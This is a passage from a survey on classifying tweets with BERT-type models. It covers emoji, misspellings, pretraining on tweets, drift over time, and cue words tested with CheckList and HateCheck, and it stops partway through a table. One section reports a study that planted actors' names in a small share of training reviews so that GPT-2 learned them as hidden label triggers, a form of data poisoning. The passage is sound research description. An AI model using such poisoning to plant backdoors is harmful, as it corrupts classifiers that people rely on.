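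An emoji can matter much more if it carries the opinion itself. The smileys that probably determined the labels of the NLTK tweets are an extreme case. In a competition on recognising emotions, the system described in *IIIDYT at IEST 2018* (2018) was right on 76.6 percent of tweets with emoji and 68.0 percent of those without. But a few emoji, such as the confused face, made it less accurate.

Emoji can also turn a harmless sentence into an insult. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) point out that "My new manager is a woman" is neutral until a disgusted face follows it. They wrote 3,930 short statements like this to test existing hate-speech classifiers, which did poorly. They then had ten people write posts with emoji that a classifier would get wrong, retrained it on these posts and repeated the process twice. Training on the resulting 5,912 examples made classifiers substantially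 better at recognising hate expressed with emoji, and the classifiers remained good at recognising hate in plain text.

Another option is to give emoji their own entries in the vocabulary. *Time to Take Emoji Seriously* (2019) added 3,627 entries for emoji and their names to a multilingual BERT and continued its pretraining. This avoids both the unknown marker and splitting emoji into bytes, but the model needs enough text with emoji to learn the new entries.

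### Correcting the spelling

Correcting a post before classifying it helped older classifiers. *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019) reports that leaving out this kind of clean-up lowered the scores of almost all the methods tested, most of which predate BERT.

*BERTweet* (2020) reports that replacing unusual words in tweets with dictionary forms generally didn't improve pretrained models. On one set of tweets in which the models had to find names, RoBERTa-large scored 55.4 without the replacements and 54.8 with them. *A Fast Randomized Algorithm for Massive Text Normalization* (2021) reports that two standard spelling correctors failed to improve even a simple classifier's sentiment labels, and attributes this to the difference between Twitter's style and formal writing.

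Correction can also remove useful information. Changing "goooood" to "good" loses the emphasis. Some words have more than one correct spelling, such as "labor" and "labour", and a corrector may replace an unfamiliar name with an ordinary word.

### Training on misspelled text

A classifier can also learn to handle misspellings if some of its training examples contain them. Aluguvelly tested this approach on "no cap" and similar phrases. Including such phrases in ELECTRA-small's training data raised its score on sentences that contained them from 80.2 to 89.4 percent. Deleting the phrases with a fixed list gave only 82.4 percent.

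Training on artificial misspellings cannot cover every possible misspelling. Sperduti and Moreo describe a translation experiment in which models trained on one type of typo still did noticeably worse on other types. They also warn that artificial examples make some errors more common in training than in real texts, and that spelling habits change.

Training on spellings copied from real tweets reduces this problem. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation using Lexical Transformations and Label Injection for Twitter Data* (2023) replaced words in standard English training texts with spellings from real tweets, such as "u" or "youuuu" for "you". Of the changes it tested, this one improved BERT-base the most on Twitter data. The task, though, was labeling individual words, not whole posts.

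### Models that read letters or pictures

A more radical solution is to stop using subwords, but swapping the tokenizer of a trained model isn't enough. Kumar and colleagues tested BERT on judging how similar two sentences are. Even without typos, its score fell from 0.89 to 0.69 when they gave it whole words and to 0.73 when they gave it sequences of up to six letters, because many of the new units had no entry in its vocabulary.

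El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020) pretrained a new model, CharacterBERT, which gives each letter a short vector of 16 numbers. Small filters look for patterns in runs of one to seven letters, and the model combines the results into one vector for the whole word. A typo changes only some of these patterns, and a word always counts as one unit, however odd its spelling.

The CharacterBERT paper compares the model with a BERT pretrained in the same way, testing both on pairs of sentences from medical notes. On clean text, the two were less than one point apart. When 40 percent of the words in the test set were misspelled, CharacterBERT led by about five points. Both improved when the training data also contained misspellings, and CharacterBERT stayed ahead. It took 55 hours to pretrain, compared with 26.5 for BERT, but was slightly faster at labelling new texts.

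PIXEL reads text as an image divided into small patches and, in pretraining, learns to fill in hidden ones. A typo changes only a small part of the image. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, found that PIXEL loses substantially less accuracy than BERT as typos increase and can become more accurate than BERT when there are many.

On film-review sentences without typos, PIXEL got 85.9 percent right and BERT 92.3 percent. This 6.4-point gap is about as large as the 6.8 points BERT lost in 2020 when every sentence contained a typo in a random word, so PIXEL would be more accurate than BERT only on badly misspelled posts.

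PIXEL is harder to fine-tune than BERT. In a test with six learning rates and ten runs at each, BERT trained successfully every time, while PIXEL failed in all ten runs at both the lowest and the highest rate. PIXEL also needs more labelled data. When Tang and colleagues increased the number of training sentences from 2,000 to 8,000, PIXEL's accuracy rose by 12 points and BERT's by only two. This is a serious drawback for tweets, since TweetEval's irony and emotion tasks have only about 3,000 training examples each.

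## Training on tweets, and language that changes over time

CharacterBERT and PIXEL change how a model takes in unusual spellings. A more common remedy keeps the subwords but pretrains the model on tweets. This could help with tone, topics and names as well as spelling. But those tweets come from particular years, and people's words and subjects keep changing.

### Three ways to pretrain a model for tweets

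Researchers who want to classify tweets can start from three kinds of pretrained model:

- a general model, such as RoBERTa, which has learned from books, news and web pages
- a model trained from scratch on tweets, which starts with random weights and usually has its own vocabulary built from tweets
- a general model trained further on tweets, which keeps its weights and vocabulary and repeats the hidden-word exercise on tweets

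Fine-tuning on labelled tweets then works the same way for all of them.

Barbieri and colleagues compared these options on TweetEval, using the RoBERTa-base design each time and 60 million tweets from May 2018 to August 2019. The test scores are averages of three runs:

| Task | General model | Tweets from scratch | General, then tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 30.9 | 29.3 | 31.4 |
| Emotion | 76.1 | 72.0 | 78.5 |
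| Hate speech | 46.6 | 46.9 | 52.3 |
| Irony | 59.7 | 65.4 | 61.7 |
| Offensive language | 79.5 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| Sentiment | 71.3 | 69.1 | 72.6 |
| Stance | 68.0 | 66.7 | 69.3 |

Further training raised the score on every task, by 0.5 points (emoji) to 5.7 points (hate speech). The model trained from scratch scored lower than the general model on five tasks and clearly higher only on irony.

Barbieri and colleagues give overall averages of 61.3 for the general model, 61.0 for the one trained from scratch and 65.2 for the one trained further. These figures use only the run with the best validation score for each task. Averaging all three runs gives 61.7, 60.9 and 63.8, so the gain from further training falls from about 4 points to about 2. The smaller figure is more reliable because a single run depends more on chance.

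The model trained from scratch came within a point of RoBERTa on average, even though its 60 million tweets amount to only 3.6 gigabytes of text and RoBERTa was trained on 160 gigabytes. Barbieri and colleagues expect that more tweets would improve the model.

### BERTweet, TimeLM and similar models

The BERTweet team trained their model from scratch on 850 million tweets (80 gigabytes), nearly all from 2012 to 2019. It uses BERT-base's architecture, RoBERTa's training method and its own vocabulary of 64,000 subwords. The team replaced each emoji with its name. They also left out tweets of fewer than ten words, so the training data did not include the shortest posts.

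In the team's tests, BERTweet reached an average recall of 73.2 on sentiment, compared with 71.6 for RoBERTa-base. On irony its F1 score was 74.6, against 71.0. It also beat RoBERTa-large, which has nearly three times as many weights, on both tasks.

The advantage may be larger without fine-tuning. For a student project, *Classifying Tweet Sentiment Using the Hidden State and Attention Matrix* (2021), Macrì, Murphy and colleagues trained the same simple classifier on vectors from BERT and BERTweet, leaving both models unchanged. It labeled 83.2 percent of tweets correctly with BERT's vectors and 88.0 percent with BERTweet's. Fine-tuning probably lets a general model learn some of what its original training lacked.

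In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) took RoBERTa-base, a general model, and continued its pretraining on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019. They then added 4.2 million tweets every three months and released a new version each time. To keep out bots, they removed the one percent of users who posted most, and they also deleted near-duplicate tweets.

Loureiro and colleagues report average TweetEval scores of 67.9 for BERTweet, 66.2 for the TimeLM version trained on tweets up to the end of 2021, and 65.2 for Barbieri and colleagues' model. BERTweet's lead comes entirely from irony, where it scored 82.1 and TimeLM 64.5. Loureiro and colleagues suspect a data leak, because BERTweet may have learned from the irony dataset's own tweets with the hashtag #irony still attached. The dataset's creators found ironic tweets by searching for that hashtag, and BERTweet is the only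 one of these models whose pretraining covers 2014 and 2015, when people posted them.

Excluding the irony task, the averages are 66.4 for TimeLM, 65.7 for Barbieri and colleagues' model, 65.5 for BERTweet and 62.3 for plain RoBERTa-base. Pretraining on tweets therefore seems to add 3 to 4 points on the other six tasks, though these are single runs. BERTweet, trained on 850 million tweets, did no better than a general model trained further on 60 million.

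Other teams have also either continued training existing models or started from scratch. *TweetBERT* (2020) describes two models trained further on tweets, one starting from BERT's weights and the other from those of ALBERT, a smaller relative. Neagu (2025), in *BERTweetRO*, trained eight models from scratch on only 51,000 Romanian tweets, less than a thousandth of Barbieri and colleagues' collection. The best mostly came second to a multilingual BERT that had no special training on Romanian tweets.

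### Gains by task and model size

SuperTweetEval allows a comparison at two sizes. Antypas and colleagues fine-tuned the base and large versions of both RoBERTa and TimeLM:

| Task | RoBERTa-base | TimeLM-base | RoBERTa-large | TimeLM-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 71.1 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| Topic | 45.3 | 36.7 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Word meaning | 65.1 | 68.1 | 63.9 | 68.4 |
| Emoji | 31.6 | 33.5 | 34.1 | 35.6 |
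| Sentiment | 50.8 | 51.9 | 54.5 | 54.7 |
| Name and definition | 83.2 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 85.3 |
| Emotion | 55.3 | 55.6 | 58.0 | 58.5 |

Among the base models, TimeLM gains 8.3 points on hate speech and loses 8.7 on topics. Among the large models, it gains less than half a point on either task.

One possible reason is that a larger general model already learns from ordinary text much of what a smaller one has to learn from tweets. This fits the hate-speech results, where RoBERTa-large scores 11 points higher than RoBERTa-base, but it doesn't explain why training on tweets would make a small model worse at recognising topics.

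Poor fine-tuning is a more likely cause there. OPT-125M, a text-generating model about the same size as RoBERTa-base, scored 55.7 on topics and 76.3 on hate speech. Both base models scored far lower on topics, as did RoBERTa-base on hate speech. Antypas and colleagues tried ten random combinations of settings per model, which may not have been enough for 19 topics and 4,585 training tweets. RoBERTa-large's score of 22.3 on rating how intimate a tweet is, compared with 52.4 for RoBERTa-base, also looks like a training failure. The changes of eight points in either direction are therefore weak evidence about the value of training on tweets.

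The gains on word meaning (3.1 and 4.5 points) and emoji (1.9 and 1.6) are more convincing because they appear at both sizes. Only the word-meaning task directly involves time, since it compares two tweets from different periods.

### What changes over time

One of its examples is a pair of tweets containing the word "delta". One says "The minute I can walk well I'm going to delta pot", and in the other, a vaccinated person worries about the "new delta variant". Before the pandemic, "delta" in a tweet might have meant an airline or the mouth of a river, but in 2021 it very often meant a form of the coronavirus. Google released BERT in 2018, so its pretraining text can't contain the newer meaning.

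Language drifts when new names and topics appear, as Covid did, and when existing words acquire new meanings or a new tone. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a type of ham whose name became a political insult.

The mix of labels can also change, even when language doesn't. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, collected tweets by US politicians. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. Suppose a slogan appears in 1.5 percent of Republican and 2 percent of Democratic tweets in both years. Among 2,000 Republican and 1,000 Democratic tweets, 30 Republican and 20 Democratic tweets contain it, so "Republican" is the better guess. If the totals are swapped, the counts become 15 and 40,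 and "Democrat" is the better guess, even though each party still uses the slogan at the same rate.

Loureiro and colleagues measured drift by how well a model fills in hidden words. They hid each token of a tweet in turn and recorded the probability p that the model gave to the correct one. Over N tokens, the score is

pseudo-perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

The TimeLM version updated to March 2020 typically gave the correct token a probability of 22 percent on tweets from January to March 2020 and 19 percent on tweets from the end of 2021 (pseudo-perplexities of 4.52 and 5.14, where lower is better). Newer versions did better on the newer tweets, though they had also trained on more tweets. To separate the effect of newer data from that of more data, Loureiro and colleagues trained one version on twice as many tweets from the third quarter of 2021. This improved its score on fourth-quarter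 tweets less than a third as much as adding fourth-quarter tweets did.

The updates changed how the model filled in missing words. For "I keep forgetting to bring a ...", the version from early 2020 predicted "bag", "purse" or "charger", while the next version ranked "mask" first. Only the version from the end of 2021 completed "Looking forward to watching ... Game tonight!" with "Squid", a reference to the television series *Squid Game*.

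A model that is worse at guessing hidden words may still label posts correctly, since many labels don't depend on the new words. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested this with 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", in place of a word with the same meaning. Four RoBERTa models trained to detect hate speech gave the two sentences different labels in 3.5 to 6.5 percent of the pairs.

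### The hate-speech gap in TweetEval

The drop in TweetEval's hate-speech scores is much larger. RoBERTa-base scored 76.5 on the validation tweets and 46.6 on the test tweets, which come from another period. Barbieri and colleagues, like the organisers of the original competition, attribute the drop to the different dates, which led to different topics. The other models also lost between 20 and 36 points, so the cause is mainly the data, not BERT-type classifiers.

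However, something other than the dates could be the cause. The organisers may have used different search words or accounts to find the test tweets, which would make the topics differ even if all the tweets came from the same week. The labellers may also have applied the definition of hate speech differently to the two sets.

Some of the gap may come from tuning, because Barbieri and colleagues chose the learning rate and the stopping point by the validation score. This effect is usually small. Sentiment scores were the same on the validation and test sets, and scores for emotion and offensive language were higher on the test set. But the irony score was 14 points lower on the test set, with no reported difference in dates between the two sets, so large drops can have causes other than time.

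Later results also suggest that out-of-date information is only part of the problem. Xia and colleagues' fine-tuning method raised RoBERTa's test score on this task by about 13 points without using any newer tweets. The best system in the original competition reached 65.1, although Barbieri and colleagues caution that this score isn't directly comparable. A good part of the loss therefore seems to depend on how a classifier learns from the older tweets.

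To find out how much of the error is due to language changing over time, someone would have to train a second classifier on labelled tweets from the test period and compare the two. TweetEval doesn't include this comparison.

### Measuring the effect of time

Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, ran such a comparison on other datasets. They fine-tuned ten BERT-type models, eight of them pretrained on tweets, in two ways. One training set contained only tweets older than the test tweets. The other had the same size but also included tweets from the test period, though never the tweets used for testing. The table shows how much lower the scores were with only older tweets:

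| Task | Average loss in points |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | 4.5 |
| Finding names in a tweet | 2.4 |
| Matching a name with a definition | 1.7 |
| Topic | 0.8 |
| Sentiment | −0.1 |

Ushio and Camacho-Collados attribute the order to how much each task depends on particular people and events. A reader can usually tell whether a tweet is happy or angry without knowing who it is about.

The hate-speech result has little to do with changes in English. The training tweets end on 3 March 2015 and the test tweets run from 4 to 14 March. Many of the tweets are about the television cooking competition *My Kitchen Rules*. In one, which the dataset labels not hateful, a viewer wants to slap a contestant "back to WA". Every model mislabelled this tweet in every run when trained only on older tweets, but they all got it right when newer ones were added. They had probably learned from the extra tweets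 how the dataset labels insults to that week's contestants.

The share of hateful tweets also differed between the periods. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados gave both training sets the same mix of labels, the relative gain in accuracy from newer tweets shrank from 5.2 to 3.1 percent. So about two fifths of this modest gain came from the label mix.

Luu and colleagues measured how many points a model loses for each year between its training data and its test data. For each test year, they compared a model trained on labeled data from that year with models trained on labeled data from other years, then fitted a line through the differences. The slope of that line is the loss per year. Because the models being compared are tested on the same tweets, a year with unusually hard tweets can't be mistaken for decay.

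GPT-2, a text-generating model, lost 7.7 F1 points per year at recognising a politician's party from a single tweet. It lost only 1.0 per year at deciding whether a name in a tweet refers to a person, an organisation or a place, and 0.3 at predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. Luu and colleagues report similar patterns for BERT and RoBERTa in preliminary tests.

The party task is an extreme case because politicians tweet about current events and, as described above, the label mix reversed. In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) controlled for this change by keeping the label mix the same in every year. They trained and tested classifiers on all pairs of years, using tweets about gender equality, general tweets labelled by sentiment, and Amazon book reviews. Performance still fell as the gap between training and test years grew, and it fell more on the tweets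 than on the reviews.

About 60 percent of the distinct words in the tweet collections occur in only one year. This overstates how much the language changes, because the count includes one-off typos and names, and a word that occurs once counts as much as "the". Words used every year make up a larger part of the vocabulary in the book reviews than in the tweets, even though the reviews span 19 years.

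Changes in the label mix can also pass for drift in newer studies. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The F1 score of GPT-4o, an LLM, for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and most of the other models declined too. They suggest that models rely on older meanings of words. But the share of hateful posts apparently fell as well. FLAN-T5-small, one of the models, seems to have called every post harmless. The F1 score of such a model for the harmless label depends only on the share q of harmless posts:

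F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

Its score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, so about 50 percent of the posts were harmless in 2017 and 71 percent in 2022. GPT-4o's scores for 2017 imply that it caught about 81 percent of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 31 percent of the harmless ones. With the same rates on the 2022 posts, its F1 score for hateful posts would have been about 0.63. The larger share of harmless posts could therefore explain most of the fall to 0.60 without any change in language.

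According to *HALTT* (2026), studies consistently find that hate-speech classifiers get sharply worse on data far from their training period. Controlled comparisons also find a decline, but they make its size less certain.

### New tweets or new labels

There are two ways to update an ageing classifier. Researchers can continue its pretraining on recent tweets, which needs no labels, or fine-tune it on recent labelled tweets. Luu and colleagues tried both on the party task. These are the F1 scores on tweets from 2020:

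| Labelled tweets from | No extra pretraining | Extra pretraining on 2015 tweets | Extra pretraining on 2020 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| 2020 | 78.0 | 76.9 | 78.3 |

New labels raised the score by 29.6 points, and extra pretraining on new tweets raised it by 2.4. Luu and colleagues found the same pattern on their other tasks, though extra pretraining was more useful for scientific texts.

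Ushio and Camacho-Collados came to a similar conclusion about tweet-pretrained models. Some of their ten models were pretrained on data that included tweets from the test period, but on average newer labels helped both these models and the rest. On the two tasks involving names, both groups benefited almost equally.

By filling in hidden words, a model can learn that "delta" now occurs near "variant" and "vaccine". It can't learn this way which party has taken up a slogan, or whether labellers count an insult to a contestant as hate speech, because only labelled examples contain that information.

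### Recent comparisons and access to X

Little recent evidence shows whether tweet-pretrained models still outperform other BERT-type models. Dencker and colleagues (2026) compared four multilingual models on English and Danish posts, and the one pretrained on tweets was not the best. Plain RoBERTa, fine-tuned with Xia and colleagues' 2025 method, roughly matches the model that Barbieri and colleagues trained further on tweets.

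Researchers still choose tweet-pretrained models for new projects. Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram*, fine-tuned BERTweet to classify the stance of Telegram messages. It classified 72.1 percent correctly, 8 to 11 points more than keyword matching and a DeBERTa model with no task-specific training. Only BERTweet was fine-tuned, so the comparison shows the value of labelled examples but not whether plain RoBERTa would have done as well.

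Updating these models has become harder. BERTweet's tweets come mostly from Twitter Stream, a public archive that stops in mid-2021, according to Neagu. Loureiro and colleagues collected the tweets for their TimeLMs through Twitter's free access for academics, which the company ended in 2023. They had planned to release a new TimeLM every three months, but the newest one that Ushio and Camacho-Collados tested in 2024 was trained on tweets only up to December 2022.

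The results on new labels suggest that this matters less than it might seem, because a project can label a few hundred or a few thousand recent posts without access to 100 million unlabelled ones. Zafeiropoulos and colleagues labelled 736 messages, working with a collection that runs from May 2021 to June 2026, after BERTweet's newest pretraining tweets, which date from March 2020.

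## Classifiers that react to single words

New labels teach a classifier what people currently consider offensive or hateful, but any set of labels can also teach it misleading patterns. If nearly all training tweets containing a certain word have the same label, the classifier may give that label to every tweet with the word. The word is then a cue word. For example, "great" would be a cue word if it outweighed the complaint in a post about a broken GPU.

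### How fine-tuning produces a cue word

Suppose a training set has 1,000 tweets, 200 of them offensive, and 50 tweets contain the word "sucks":

| | Offensive | Harmless | Share offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "sucks" | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Without "sucks" | 155 | 795 | 16% |
| All tweets | 200 | 800 | 20% |

A classifier that knows nothing about words does best by giving every tweet a probability of 0.2 of being offensive. Of the 50 tweets with "sucks", 45 are offensive, so its penalty on them is 45 × −ln(0.2) + 5 × −ln(0.8), or 73.5. If it learns to answer 0.9 whenever "sucks" appears, the penalty falls to 16.3. Learning this one word removes 78 percent of the penalty. Learning to recognise the five harmless tweets could remove the rest, but five examples are very few to learn from.

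An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem. If the test tweets come from the same source as the training tweets, about nine in ten of those with "sucks" are also offensive, so the crude rule labels most of them correctly.

Even rare words can become cue words. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in two-sentence excerpts from film reviews, so that one name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. They planted names in 0.3 percent of the 24,862 training reviews, then fine-tuned GPT-2. The model correctly classified 84.1 percent of the positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54.3 percent with the "negative" actor's name inserted. On negative reviews, inserting the "positive" actor's name lowered accuracy from 69.9 to 33.4 percent. When 1 percent of the training reviews contained a planted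 name, the model almost always predicted the label that name had appeared with in training.

Even an imperfect cue can mislead the classifier. In another version, a fifth of the reviews with a planted name had the opposite label, and the misleading names still lowered performance by 4 points.

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the effect inside the model. Early layers add information to the name's vector, and a few attention operations in late layers carry that information to the last token, from which the model predicts the label. When they copied the output of these parts from a review with a planted name into the same review with a random name, they reproduced more than half of the effect.

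An actor's name has nothing to do with whether a review is positive, so a classifier should ignore it. "Sucks" is a real sign of an insult, and the classifier should use it, but other words should be able to outweigh it.

Short posts often lack those other words. In the table, the odds that a tweet with "sucks" is offensive are 9 to 1. If the tweet also contains independent clues that it is harmless, each as reliable as the 70 percent clues in the earlier clue-counting example, each one divides the odds by 7/3. Two such clues leave the odds at 1.7 to 1 in favour of "offensive", so it takes a third to change the label. A ten-word tweet often has fewer than three, though a long comment may well have enough.

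### An offensive-tweet classifier from 2019

In *UM-IU@LING at SemEval-2019 Task 6*, Zhu, Tian and Kübler (2019) fine-tuned BERT on 13,240 tweets to recognise offensive ones. The model reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 and came third out of 103 entries in a competition.

BERT's mistakes suggest that it relied on cue words. One user wrote that it "actually sucks so much" to be able to attend only the last day of a music festival. BERT labeled the tweet offensive, though it insults nobody. Another user, writing about a boycott of the American football league, added "F that league". BERT did not label this tweet offensive, probably because the only offensive word was reduced to a single letter.

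Zhu and colleagues conclude that the classifier reacts to trigger words but may be unable to interpret them in context. This is plausible, but they show only three errors and don't report how often each kind occurs. They also didn't remove "sucks" from the festival tweet to check whether BERT's label would change.

### CheckList

Researchers can check this kind of explanation by writing test sentences for the purpose. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a method for this called CheckList, with three types of test:

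- simple sentences with an obvious label, which a program generates in large numbers from templates such as "I didn't love the [thing]"
- changes that should not affect the label, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline
- changes that should push the answer in a known direction, such as adding "You are lame" to the tweet

They tested BERT and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on film-review sentences, and sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The table shows how often each failed, in percent:

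| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional." | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

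BERT usually labels "not poor" correctly, so the word "poor" alone doesn't determine the label. BERT fails far more often when the negation comes at the end of the sentence. RoBERTa handles that case well but mislabels more than half of the examples in which a question is answered with "no".

These failures did not show up in the ordinary test data. About 18 percent of the film-review sentences contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5 percent of those correctly. Many of these sentences presumably contain other clues to the opinion, which the template sentences lack.

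Some words that should be neutral also affected BERT's predictions. Replacing a place name in an airline tweet changed the prediction 7.6 percent of the time. BERT labeled sentences like "I am a black woman" negative when they described the person as black, gay, lesbian or atheist, and positive when they described the person as Asian or straight.

The failure rates don't measure how often a classifier mislabels real tweets, because each template produces many nearly identical sentences. A classifier that can't handle one template may fail on hundreds of its sentences.

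### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to hate speech. They interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate and asked what moderation systems get wrong. They used these interviews and earlier research to build 29 tests with 3,728 cases, which average about nine words. Eighteen tests contain hateful statements, and the other eleven contain harmless ones that resemble them.

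They fine-tuned one BERT model on 24,783 tweets and another on 99,996, and also tested Google's Perspective. The figures are percentages of correct labels:

| Type of case | Correct label | BERT, smaller training set | BERT, larger training set | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing that attacks nobody | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Neutral mention of a group, such as "I live with two [group]" | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
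| Slur that the targeted group has reclaimed | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
| Hate with letters replaced by digits, as in "sh1t" | Hateful | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 |

Overall, the two BERT models got 63.2 and 60.2 percent right. Calling every case hateful would have scored 68.8 percent.

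The BERT models labelled only about one in eight of the negated statements correctly, whereas guessing would get about half right. Something in these sentences must have pushed the models towards "hateful", probably words such as "die" combined with the name of a group.

Swear words did not have this effect, although tweets that contain them are often labeled abusive in other collections. The training data probably explains the difference. Both training collections label hateful tweets separately from merely offensive or abusive ones, and Röttger and colleagues merged all the non-hateful labels into one. BERT was therefore trained on many tweets that contained swear words and were labeled "not hateful".

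The results for individual slurs also suggest that the errors come from the training data. The two BERT models have the same design but were trained on different tweets. The first mislabelled all 15 harmless uses of "queer", while the second got 11 right. With a reclaimed slur for Black people, the first model got 17 of 19 cases right and the second got none right.

Röttger and colleagues point out that good results on HateCheck are harder to interpret than bad ones. Passing a test shows only that the classifier doesn't have the weakness being tested on the test's sentences.

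### Later versions of HateCheck

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers Southeast Asian languages, including Thai and Tagalog, and tests LLMs.

Other researchers have tested LLMs on the English version. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that three LLMs mislabelled quoted hate 77 to 94 percent of the time. The four LLMs that Wang and Song (2026) tested in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* did much better, with an average accuracy of at least 95 percent across the hateful and harmless labels. The one that did worst on quoted hate mislabelled 27 of 173 cases.

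The 2020 BERT model with the smaller training set missed hate against women about twice as often as hate against other groups. Wang and Song found the same weakness in two of the four LLMs, which missed more hateful statements about women than otherwise identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. For example, one LLM labeled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labeled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

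### Cue words and missing context

A cue-word error can look like a missing-context error because the classifier misinterprets a word in both cases. The errors differ in whether the post contains enough information to label it. Nobody can label "Found the short guy!" without the comment it answers. "No Muslim deserves to die" is clear on its own, so a classifier that labels it hateful has failed to use the word "no".

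Researchers can check whether missing context caused an error by showing the post to several people without the conversation around it. Röttger and colleagues had five people label each of the original 3,901 cases in HateCheck. At least four of the five chose the intended label for 99.4 percent of the cases, and the researchers removed the rest. Missing context therefore can't explain the errors classifiers make on HateCheck.

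Real posts can have both problems. Whether a slur is an insult or a reclaimed word often depends on who wrote it, which may not be clear from the text. Giving the classifier the surrounding conversation or information about the author could help with slurs, but not with the sentence about Muslims.

### When length is the cue

A cue can also be a property of the whole text, such as its length. Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, fine-tuned BERT to tell real news articles from fake ones, and it classified 92.1 percent correctly. In the training data, 72 percent of the real articles but only 45 percent of the fake ones filled BERT's limit of 512 tokens. Removing sentences from 100 real articles lowered the model's accuracy on them from about 90 to 12 percent, while removing sentences from 100 fake articles raised its accuracy on those to 100 percent.

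Pal and Tople conclude that BERT had learned to treat short articles as fake. This fits the results, but length was a fairly weak clue in the training data. If real and fake articles were equally common, a rule based on length alone would be right only 63.5 percent of the time. Shortening an article also removes names and phrases that mark it as real, and BERT may label an article fake when it contains few of them. Adding neutral text to short articles would help separate the two explanations.

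If most short tweets in a training set are harmless, a classifier may learn to label short tweets harmless. Its errors on short offensive tweets would then come from the training data, not from the tweets having too few words.

### Rebalanced data

One remedy is to change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. In the table of 1,000 tweets, this could mean keeping only five tweets from each of the four groups (with and without "sucks", offensive and harmless). Half of the tweets with "sucks" would then be offensive, but only 20 tweets would be left.

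Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) reduce this problem in *UNMASK* by retraining only the output layer on the balanced data. The rest of the model keeps what it learned from the full data.

They also find the cues automatically. An LLM suggests patterns, and a statistical test keeps those associated with one label. Another LLM then rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the meaning. If this lowers the classifier's probability for that label, the pattern counts as a cue. In online comments labelled for toxicity, BERT and RoBERTa relied on ten patterns, including the names of groups, insults and frequent use of "you".

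BERT labeled 92.6 percent of the comments correctly overall, but only 59.0 percent in the worst of 16 categories. Each category combined a label with one of eight groups mentioned in the comments. Rebalancing raised BERT's accuracy in its worst category to 71.8 percent and lowered its overall accuracy to 91.0 percent. For RoBERTa, rebalancing raised worst-category accuracy from 55.7 to 72.1 percent.

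The same procedure found no false cues among sentiment words in film reviews. Removing such a word hardly changed BERT's prediction as long as the rest of the review still expressed the same opinion. But the test doesn't show how BERT labels a complaint that contains "great", where relying on a cue word would lead to the wrong label.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether such remedies also work on new data in a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The best method on that task combined BERT with a small model that used only the cues, so that BERT had less to gain from learning them. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4 to 65.0 percent on HANS, a test set in which a common cue is misleading. On SNLI, another new dataset, accuracy stayed at about 80 percent. On the toxic comments, the same method was the weakest of the six tested.

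### Paired examples

Another remedy is to add counterfactually augmented data to the training set. People take an existing text, change as little as possible to reverse its label, and include both versions. For example, "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport", which is not sexist. Everything the two sentences share now appears with both labels, so the classifier has to learn from the difference.

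*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) shows that adding edited examples to the training data can remove cues. In a task where each example is a pair of sentences, a network that received only the second sentence got 69 percent of the labels right, which should be impossible without cues in that sentence. After training on a mix of original and edited pairs, it got 44 percent right.

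Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, tested the method with BERT on three tasks. They kept the size of the training set the same and replaced part of the original data with edited examples. The table shows macro-F1:

| Task | Same source, original data | Same source, with edited examples | New source, original data | New source, with edited examples |
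|---|---|---|---|---|
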